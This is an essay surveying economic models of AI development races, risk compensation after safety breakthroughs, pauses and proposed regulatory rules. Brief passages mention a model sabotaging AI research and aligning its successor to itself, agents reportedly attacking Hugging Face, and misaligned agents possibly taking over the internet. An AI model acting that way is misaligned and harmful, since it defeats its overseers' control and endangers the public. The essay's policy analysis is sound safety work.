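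Let Δ be the leader's head start in capability and k the capability a developer gives up for full safety. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing anything just below s − Δ/k. It will do so if that is worth more than (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

s = Δ / (k · e)

up to a maximum of 1. With a head start of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and k = 1, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. If k halves, it can afford 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. (The original model keeps k at 1 and represents cheaper safety as larger differences in capability, which comes to the same thing.)

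Here the leader spends the whole saving on safety, because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. That assumption is doubtful for companies that sell AI, since a better model attracts more customers even when its maker is already ahead.

### Spending the saving on performance

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which extra performance always helps a company compete. A curve shows the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Companies then move along the new curve towards higher performance, and competition can drive them so far that their systems are as risky as before.

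Companies can't always turn extra safety into performance. At some level, which Trager and colleagues call the performance boundary, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. If a company is already at the boundary, a safety breakthrough makes its systems safer. Breakthroughs may therefore do the most good among reckless companies, which are more likely to be there. Among moderately careful companies, a small breakthrough may achieve little, and only one large enough to bring them to the boundary is sure to help. The model doesn't consider that a breakthrough might also raise the boundary, as RLHF arguably did.

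The equations in the model by Jensen and colleagues can show both responses at once. Two developers buy compute for safety and for performance, and each becomes more likely to win as its performance improves relative to the other's. The table shows a calculation from those equations that the paper does not report. It assumes that safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, that doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, and that each developer's loss from a disaster equals the value of winning. A new method then makes safety compute twice as productive for both developers.

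| | Before the new method | After, with unchanged spending | After both developers adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for safety | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| Compute for performance | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster | 10.5 to 1 | 20.9 to 1 | 15.3 to 1 |
| Chance of a disaster | 16.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% |

Each developer cuts its safety compute by a quarter and buys 40% more compute for performance. The risk still falls, but these choices cancel almost two fifths of the possible reduction. Someone looking only at the developers' budgets would see less spending on safety and might wrongly conclude that the new method had increased the risk.

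### When a breakthrough raises total risk

Risk compensation can more than cancel a safety gain, though Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. In the Trager model, this happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and performance affects who wins in one particular way. Two other models produce the same result more easily.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using what already exists. A company keeps going as long as the percentage increase in its profits from the next step would exceed the hazard of taking it.

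In a simple case of this model, each month of progress raises a company's profits by 2%, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. Both companies stop after 20 months, when the hazard reaches 2%, and the chance of a disaster along the way is 18%. If a safety method halves the hazard at every level of the technology, the companies continue for 40 months, and the chance of a disaster rises to 33%. A company with no rivals would do the same, so the result doesn't depend on competition. The risk rises only if profits can keep growing past the 20-month level. If the companies could not have gone beyond that level, halving the hazard would have cut the risk to under 10%.

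A breakthrough can also backfire by leading people to use a technology they had been holding back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing for a decisive advantage. Each can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

In one of the draft's examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, both states can settle on waiting, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. The draft's formulas imply that the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time when the powerful version's risk is 21%, and about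 17% of the time when it is 16%. Even if that risk fell to 6%, the race would end in disaster about 6% of the time, which is still more often than when the risk was 21% and both states waited.

When both states are so hostile that they deploy the powerful version anyway, every safety improvement lowers the total risk, as it does for companies at the performance boundary. Safety improvements are dangerous when they lead people to use a technology they were only just refusing to use. Stafford and colleagues mention fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had held back from deploying partly because they feared terrible mistakes. A similar danger could arise if an AI company had paused a model over safety and a new safeguard made it just acceptable to resume.

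### Cheaper compute for everyone

Automated researchers run on compute, so cheaper compute makes both safety research and capability research cheaper. Jensen and colleagues find that when the competing developers are identical, this makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. Here α is how well safety scales with compute, β is how well performance scales with compute, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

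If α and β are both 0.5, a developer that quadruples all its compute doubles its performance. The extra safety compute doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ, where θ measures how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve. The two effects cancel when θ is 1, while the odds fall by 29% when θ is 1.5 and rise by 41% when it is 0.5. Cheap AI labour therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the odds improve.

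The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, when a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level.

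When few firms compete, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms put some of them into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. If AI labour works like any other resource, it should do more for safety in an industry with two leading developers than in one with ten.

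### How much of the gain three racing developers give back

Gan quantifies the offset in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which adds competition to his takeoff model. Three developers each choose a constant research share, with safety fixed at 5% of compute. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys the value of all three developers. Gan sets the importance of a head start so that the developers choose a 50% research share, as in his main scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

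He then changes the safety yield and lets the developers choose again. "Unchanged speed" in the table means they keep the 50% research share.

| Safety yield relative to the main scenario | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share they choose | Risk after they adjust | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | No gain |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | n/a |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% | 26% |
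| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

Better safety research lowers the risk in every case, even though it makes the race faster. When safety research yields twice as much, developers lose a smaller share of the safety gain than when it yields 1.5 times as much, because they run out of compute to reallocate. Spending 95% of compute on research and 5% on safety leaves nothing for customers, so this limit acts like a cap on performance.

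A one-month delay in the main scenario illustrates why developers speed up. If all three developers arrived a month later, the total hazard over the takeoff period would fall by about 0.083. If only one did, it would fall by a third of that, or 0.028, because the other two systems would be as dangerous as before. The developer that waits alone also loses about the same amount, of which 0.0025 comes from receiving the prize later and 0.025 from a lower chance of winning it. If all three waited together, nobody's chance of winning would change.

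A higher yield affects this decision in two ways. The developer learns more in the extra month, but earlier research has already removed more of the danger, so the new knowledge has less left to prevent. In Gan's main scenario, the second effect is slightly stronger, so waiting is no longer worthwhile at a 50% research share. The developers then speed up until waiting is worthwhile again.

Developers also speed up when the yield is low, for a different reason. At three quarters of the usual yield, they learn too little from a month of waiting to justify losing ground at any research share, so they go to the 95% limit. Their faster race raises the risk from 85.7% to 89.1%. If waiting produced no safety learning, it would only prolong everyone's exposure to the existing models, so even developers who could coordinate would have no reason to slow down. Disappointing results from automated safety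 research could therefore make a race both faster and more dangerous.

Developers respond similarly to a higher alignment tax. When Gan makes every developer put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the research share rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 53.6%. His equations imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if developers had not sped up, so faster racing again cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

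These responses depend on how many developers are racing. With two, the research share is only 11% and the risk is 53%. With four or five, the share is already at the 95% limit before safety gets cheaper, and the risk is 81%.

### When faster safety progress slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion than Gan. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Both companies face a hazard when the more advanced one is above the threshold, and there is no risk otherwise.

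The companies can race forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing together only as fast as the threshold moves. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither company would gain by abandoning alone. The table shows which patterns are equilibria in a simple case where a company's profits grow at rate 2 as its own capability rises and shrink at rate 1 as its rival's rises, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.6.

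| Speed of safety progress | Pacing needs a hazard of at least | Racing needs a hazard of at most | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress helps because companies give up less growth by staying safe. At a speed of 0.2, a company that stays at the threshold grows at 20% of the rate it could reach, compared with 80% at a speed of 0.8. But faster progress doesn't guarantee restraint. In the middle row, both companies may prefer pacing but keep racing because each expects the other to race. If the hazard rises gradually above the threshold instead of jumping, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as capability.

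The results differ largely because the models assume safety progress has different effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it lets companies grow at a certain speed without any risk. In Gan's model, the hazard shrinks but never disappears, so companies have no safe speed to settle on. The developers in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond whenever a rival speeds up.

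Real developers can watch each other to some extent, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would also have to know where the threshold is. If an overconfident safety assessment put it too high, both companies could pace themselves to the wrong threshold. The model also assumes that safety advances without anyone funding it, so it can't show whether competing companies would do the research that makes pacing attractive.

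### Publishing a safety method or keeping it private

A company that invents a safety method with a lower alignment tax must decide whether to publish it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model can show how much that choice matters if each developer has its own alignment tax. The table extends the earlier example, with a head start of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. The new method cuts the tax for full safety from 1 to 0.75.

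| Who can use the method | Most safety the leader can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both developers | 0.53 | 47% |
| Only the leader | 0.80 | 20% |
| Only the runner-up | 0.32 | 68% |

The method does the most good when only the leader has it, because it effectively lengthens the leader's head start. When only the runner-up has it, the risk is higher than if nobody had invented it, because the runner-up becomes a stronger threat and the leader has to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

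This argument for secrecy assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but in Gan's model every developer's system is dangerous. If one of his three developers kept a method that raised its safety yield by 25%, and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 71.5%. If all three had the method, it would fall to 66%, even after they sped up. Publishing looks better when several companies run dangerous systems, as they do now, but secrecy looks better if one system will decide the outcome and the most careful developer is likely to build it.

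Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until they can greatly reduce the danger of the most powerful systems, because a small improvement could persuade rivals to deploy something they had been avoiding. Researchers could also make a weaker version safer to encourage people to use it instead. This advice seems hard to follow for AI, since researchers would have to know how close their rivals were to deploying. Waiting also leaves everyone less protected if those rivals deploy anyway.

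A leader could offer its research in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. In its model, the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees to stay out of the most dangerous part of the race. Paying the laggard doesn't work as well, because the laggard can take a single large payment and keep racing, while a leader paying in instalments has no reason to continue once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. But when the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

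Companies keep their head starts when they publish safety methods, but could lose them by publishing capability findings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow down as much as if they had coordinated. Gan treats this as an ideal. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the reward for speed, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

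### A comfortable lead and a close race

A leader can give up some of its lead to make its system safer. In the formula Δ / (k · e), where Δ is the lead, doubling the lead doubles the amount of safety. More rivals usually mean a smaller lead. If developers' capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two developers and 1/6 with five. A lower alignment tax helps a developer most when it already has a lead, because in this model a developer with no lead has none to give up for safety, however low the tax falls.

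A government that helps one careful developer get ahead can reduce the risk of disaster or increase it. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk as small as one likes, because the developer can win easily and still spend money on safety. But a small subsidy can increase the risk, since the developer may spend it on performance while its rivals are still close. Helping a developer usually reduces the risk if it is much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increases the risk if it is only slightly more worried. These results assume that the prize for winning has a fixed size. If better performance also brought larger rewards, even a developer with a long lead would have a reason to keep going faster.

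A developer that falls behind may take more risks. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity between the rivals is high and the laggard still has a decent chance of winning. A state that is slightly behind may gamble on technology it doesn't understand because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely. A laggard with almost no chance of winning is less dangerous, since cutting corners wouldn't help it win.

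*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led people to develop AI less safely in a simplified race played in pairs. The experiment supports the idea that being behind tempts people to take risks, but it is weak evidence about companies, whose decisions pass through boards, lawyers and safety teams.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading developer's best response depends on how far capability has moved ahead of safety. If capability is close to the safety threshold, the leader may stop and let its rival catch up, after which both can advance safely. If capability is far past the threshold, the leader keeps racing because waiting would sacrifice too much growth. Safety research that keeps up with capability from the start therefore gives a leader more reason to wait than the same research done late.

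Secret progress makes waiting riskier for the leader. If rivals see a company's capabilities only when it deploys them, the company can race unnoticed until then. If deployment comes after a six-month delay and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the company gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone responds. Faster safety progress shrinks this hidden lead, because a company that keeps to the threshold is already moving quickly. Outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR's have at Anthropic, could shorten the delay before rivals learn of new capabilities.

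### What changes if safety tools improve with capability

Gan's figure of 26–34% is the most specific estimate of how much safety developers would give back, but it depends on several of his assumptions. The developers in his model can't choose how much to spend on safety and can respond to a better yield only by changing the balance between research and customers, so the model leaves out one of the two effects of a lower tax. Serving customers also earns them nothing, so if they could choose, they would move the compute they use for customers into safety. Real companies depend on customer revenue and would give it up less readily.

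The inputs are assumptions too. Gan sets the strength of competition to produce a 50% research share, so the model doesn't predict that share independently. No strength of competition produces that share if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, or if full-speed development carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe.

The race results also assume a constant yield. If the yield rises with capability, a developer that moves faster gets better safety tools sooner and loses less safety knowledge by hurrying.

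Under Gan's equations, a developer that doubles its research share from 25% to 50% finishes about 4.1 months sooner, and 3.7 of those months come from the first half of the capability range, when its tools are still weak. If the yield of safety knowledge is constant, the developer loses about 0.35 units of that knowledge. It would lose about 0.30 if the yield were four times as high in the second half and a full-speed takeoff produced the same total knowledge. Because hurrying would then do less damage, each developer would be more willing to hurry.

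A rising yield also makes the timing of any delay matter more. In this example, a developer learns four times as much from an extra month in the second half of the range as from one in the first half. Either month sets it back equally in the race, because in Gan's model only the arrival date affects who wins the prize. A developer free to vary its speed might therefore go fast early and slow down late. It would then spend the extra month with a more dangerous model already in use, so the delay would be worthwhile only if the better tools removed more hazard than the month added.

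## Slowing capability research so that safety research can catch up

When a developer slows its capability research, its safety researchers get more time with today's models but wait longer for better ones. If AI does much of the safety research, the wait could set that research back a lot, because better models would also be better researchers.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers and rejects the argument that slowing capability research would achieve little. According to that argument, safety researchers also need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too.

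Proponents of slowing capability research argue that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of models has half as long to work on safety before the next one replaces it. The developer then reaches each new level having done less safety research.

An example shows what each side gets right. Suppose safety research produces one unit of knowledge a month with the first generation of models, two with the second and four with the third. A fast developer spends three months on each generation, and a slow one spends six.

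| | Fast developer | Slow developer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge after nine months | 21 | 12 |
| Progress after nine months | Reaches the fourth generation | Halfway through the second |
| Knowledge on reaching the fourth generation | 21 | 42 |

After nine months the slow developer knows less about safety, as the advocates of speed would predict, but it also has a much weaker model to keep safe. When it reaches the fourth generation, it knows twice as much as the fast developer did at that point. This would be true however steeply the safety yield rose, even if the third generation produced 100 units a month.

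The argument for speed therefore also assumes that researchers can learn only a limited amount from each generation of models. If they could learn everything useful from a generation in three months, another three would add nothing. That may have been roughly true of early chatbots. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because trying to align the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

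Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is finding out whether a model is dangerous. A test for hidden aims protects nobody if the developer has too much to lose by stopping when a model fails it. They also point out that laws and international agreements take time, however capable the models are.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A regulator that slows AI development may want to promise both that the risk will stay below some level and that the delay won't let a rival overtake. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises. His risk ceiling limits the hazard to 4.92% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. His deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. A full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, so the developer has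 30 months in total.

Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from using the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. If a developer put all its compute into safety research at the yield Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months, but only if safety research is productive enough. If the true yield were less than 57% of Gan's figure, the developer couldn't keep both promises even by spending all 30 months on safety research. The developer also has to fit its capability research into the same 30 months.

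In Gan's solution, the developer puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months and leaves capability where it is. It then follows the original full-speed path exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so the capability research that would have taken half of its compute now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

The table compares this plan with less demanding versions. The second column gives the lowest yield, relative to Gan's assumed yield, at which each plan achieves both promised results.

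| Plan | Lowest yield that works | Services customers lose over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling after 13 months at the assumed yield | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at a yield of 0.69, 2% at the assumed yield |
| Learn for 12 months, then keep safety at 5% | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% at the assumed yield, which breaks the ceiling |
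| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% at the assumed yield |

The five-year losses look small because compute keeps growing, so most of the services in those five years come near the end. Over the first two years, customers lose everything under the plan in the second row and about half under the plan in the last row. A company that depends on customer revenue could hardly survive the second-row plan without outside money. Better evidence about the yield would be very valuable, because a regulator that could rule out the lower yields could choose the plan with smaller losses.

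Most of the benefit comes from the extra safety research rather than the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers rules that also delay three developers by 12 months but keep safety at 5% of their compute. The best of these rules leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, while the plan that moves all spare compute into safety leaves 2% at the same yield.

The low figures depend on early knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of it is lost over the takeoff period, learning for a year and then replaying pushes the hazard above the ceiling even at the assumed yield. Staying under the ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low total risk, since a hazard that stayed at 4.92% a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is much lower under Gan's plans because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

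### When to pause

A pause in capability research lets the developer learn, but it also prolongs everyone's exposure to the current model. For a short pause, Gan calculates the hazard saved per month as

m · A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard from keeping the current model in use. At the start of the takeoff period, with safety research at its usual share, this is

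0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117

If the yield stays constant, the benefit of pausing shrinks as development continues, because less hazard remains to prevent and the current model becomes more dangerous. After about month 16, pausing does more harm than good.

The developer has a reason to wait if research yield is rising, because a later month of research produces more knowledge. It also has a reason to wait if knowledge goes out of date, because recent findings have less time to lose their value. The table shows how much these effects matter for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability compute into safety research. The chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75% in every case.

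| Rise in yield over the takeoff period | Knowledge that remains useful over the period | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3-fold | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3-fold | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

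Tripling the yield of research doesn't by itself make waiting worthwhile. A full year of research at the start already removes about 89% of the later hazard, so better research could remove little more. Waiting helps noticeably only when early knowledge also fades.

If the pause is shorter, starting later can be better. If the yield triples and knowledge lasts, Gan's equations imply that a one-month pause removes about 6% more hazard when it begins in month 12 than when it begins at the start. One month of research leaves plenty of hazard to remove, so the higher yield matters more. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that developers who can slow down only briefly should wait until AI can help a lot with safety. But they would have to time the pause well, because capability rises through the second half of its range in only three months.

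A risk ceiling can also limit when a pause can start. Suppose the yield triples, half of the knowledge fades, and the ceiling is 15% a month. A 12-month pause then works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the developer doesn't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it starts later, the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

### Four rules for slowing down

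The AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A government could enforce this fairly easily, but it would also stop most safety research. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety research if regulators could distinguish it from capability research.

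A government could instead set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter most.

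Another rule would cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, perhaps at 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors who have the same access as employees. This cap is very loose by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. Three AI companies at 1% a month would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe in 18 months. The cap would also depend on the hardest kind of safety assessment to get right, and companies would put pressure on the assessors.

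The remaining rule, a lag, would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. They could still train and sell newer models.

Gan compares versions of these rules in ten scenarios with different assumptions about safety research. The table shows how each rule changes the chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Least favourable scenario | Most favourable scenario |
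|---|---|---|
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | 21-point fall | 68-point fall |
| Minimum compute shares | 15-point fall | 71-point fall |
| Monthly risk cap | 24-point rise | 74-point fall |
| Lag on models used for research | 12-point rise | 36-point fall |

The risk cap and the lag can backfire because most of the delay they cause comes late in the takeoff period, when the models in use are already dangerous. Gan finds that late delay is worthwhile if safety research becomes more productive as models improve or compute grows, or if the danger continues after the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project expects late delay to be the most valuable, since smarter AI can do more with the time, and criticises minimum compute shares because most of the delay they add comes early. The disagreement is largely about how quickly the safety yield rises.

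### Leaving the newest models to safety research

The lag is the most interesting of the four rules for automated safety research. If regulators exempted safety work from it, a company could use its newest model to study alignment while its capability researchers had to use an older one. The safety yield would then rise with the newest model, but capability researchers' productivity would rise only with the older one.

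The effect could be large. Gan assumes that research productivity rises tenfold over the capability range. On that assumption, capability research that uses a model lagging the frontier by half the range would be only about a third as productive as with the newest model (10^−0.5 ≈ 0.32).

In the earlier example where the safety yield also rises tenfold, the developer must learn 2.8 times as fast as usual, which is more than all its compute would allow. With the lag and the same amount of compute, it has to learn only 0.9 times as fast as usual, and the required safety share is about 3%. If the lag has delayed the developer by a year, its compute will have quadrupled, which speeds up capability research and raises the required share to about 33%. That is still a high alignment tax, but the developer would have enough compute to meet it.

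Gan's main scenario can't show this advantage because it assumes a constant safety yield. If safety research achieves nothing, a lag that uses a full year of the available delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, because it only prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them too easily. Exempting only compute whose results the company must publish would be one way to avoid having to distinguish safety research from capability research.

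The exemption also weakens one of the group's main reasons for the lag, which is to delay the point at which a model can sabotage AI research and align its successor to itself. A company that uses its newest model for safety research is relying on its least tested model to align the next one. A safer exemption might let the newest model propose and run experiments while people and older models check its work and control the training of its successor.

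### What companies and governments have said

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) called for mandatory testing of powerful models by independent experts and for government power to block unsafe releases. These measures would affect when a company could release a model, but not how fast it could develop one.

A month later, employees of several competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Leike. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

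IFP reports that more than 1,300 people eventually signed. It considers "pacing" too vague to serve as a policy and proposes that governments decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to safety work or to applications of existing AI. This would have little downside if the danger never appeared, but someone would still have to set the thresholds and detect when a company crossed them.

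By September, Amodei had concluded that developers needed to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6–12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, followed by common limits within democratic countries and then an international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step, but not to slowing down on its own.

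Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, and appoint an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. The paper concludes that the accord could lower risk by improving safety work but would leave companies with the same reasons to race.

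In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He still considers a complete pause impractical and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Critics also ask who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not rest with any one company.

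### When only one developer slows down

In Gan's model of three racing developers, one developer can achieve little alone. If a common rule set the share of compute spent on capability research at the level best for all three together, each would spend only 0.06%. Takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to 6%.

If only one developer adopts that share, the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, because the other two systems remain dangerous. Their developers cut their own research share from 50% to 35%, but the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if they hadn't. The proportion is similar for a smaller cut. If one developer reduces its share to 10%, it achieves 30% of the reduction that all three would achieve by doing the same.

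The model assumes that a developer that slows down gives its spare compute to customers and keeps its safety share at 5%. A careful company could instead use that compute for safety research and publish the results, as Carlsmith (who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity) points out in an essay on restraining AI development. But the company would fall behind the frontier and might lose access to the kind of models its rivals most needed help with.

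Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Under US guidance, courts can weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting, and Gan thinks the law could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or sales. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even these meetings may raise competition concerns. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

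A law that applied to every company would avoid most of this problem, since companies would not need a private agreement. Carlsmith is relatively optimistic about such laws within one country, because governments already require detailed safety cases for nuclear power and commercial aircraft. He is more worried about international restraint, which could concentrate control over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian governments gain ground.

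### Foreign rivals and the time to catch a cheater

A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than six months because about four fifths of the rival's early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and this help shrinks as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

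The choice of rule also matters if the rival keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly risk cap and a lag on research models then both lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the global chance. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability, and the model assumes that the rival's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. This is a serious objection to a purely national lag, even one that reserves the newest models for safety work.

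If both countries slowed down, neither would fall behind the other. Carlsmith argues that an agreement to slow down may be easier to sustain than people assume. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country has a reason to race if it expects the other to. But if it expects the other to hold back, racing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, so it may prefer to hold back too. A government that doesn't believe in the danger might still race.

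Each country would also need to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but they need better tools to check what the chips are doing. IFP recommends that the United States start building these tools now, including a data centre designed for full verification.

Cheating becomes harder to deter as a pause goes on. Compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed development could reach the frozen frontier more quickly. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six months once the pause has lasted two years. As that time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring, and about 19 months into the pause, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them.

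Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable for almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Joint safety research would also help the agreement last, to about 25 months, if each country verifiably matched the other's work, because both would gain more from the pause and less from breaking it. The AI Futures Project's own plan for the United States and China calls for a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating or limits on compute growth.
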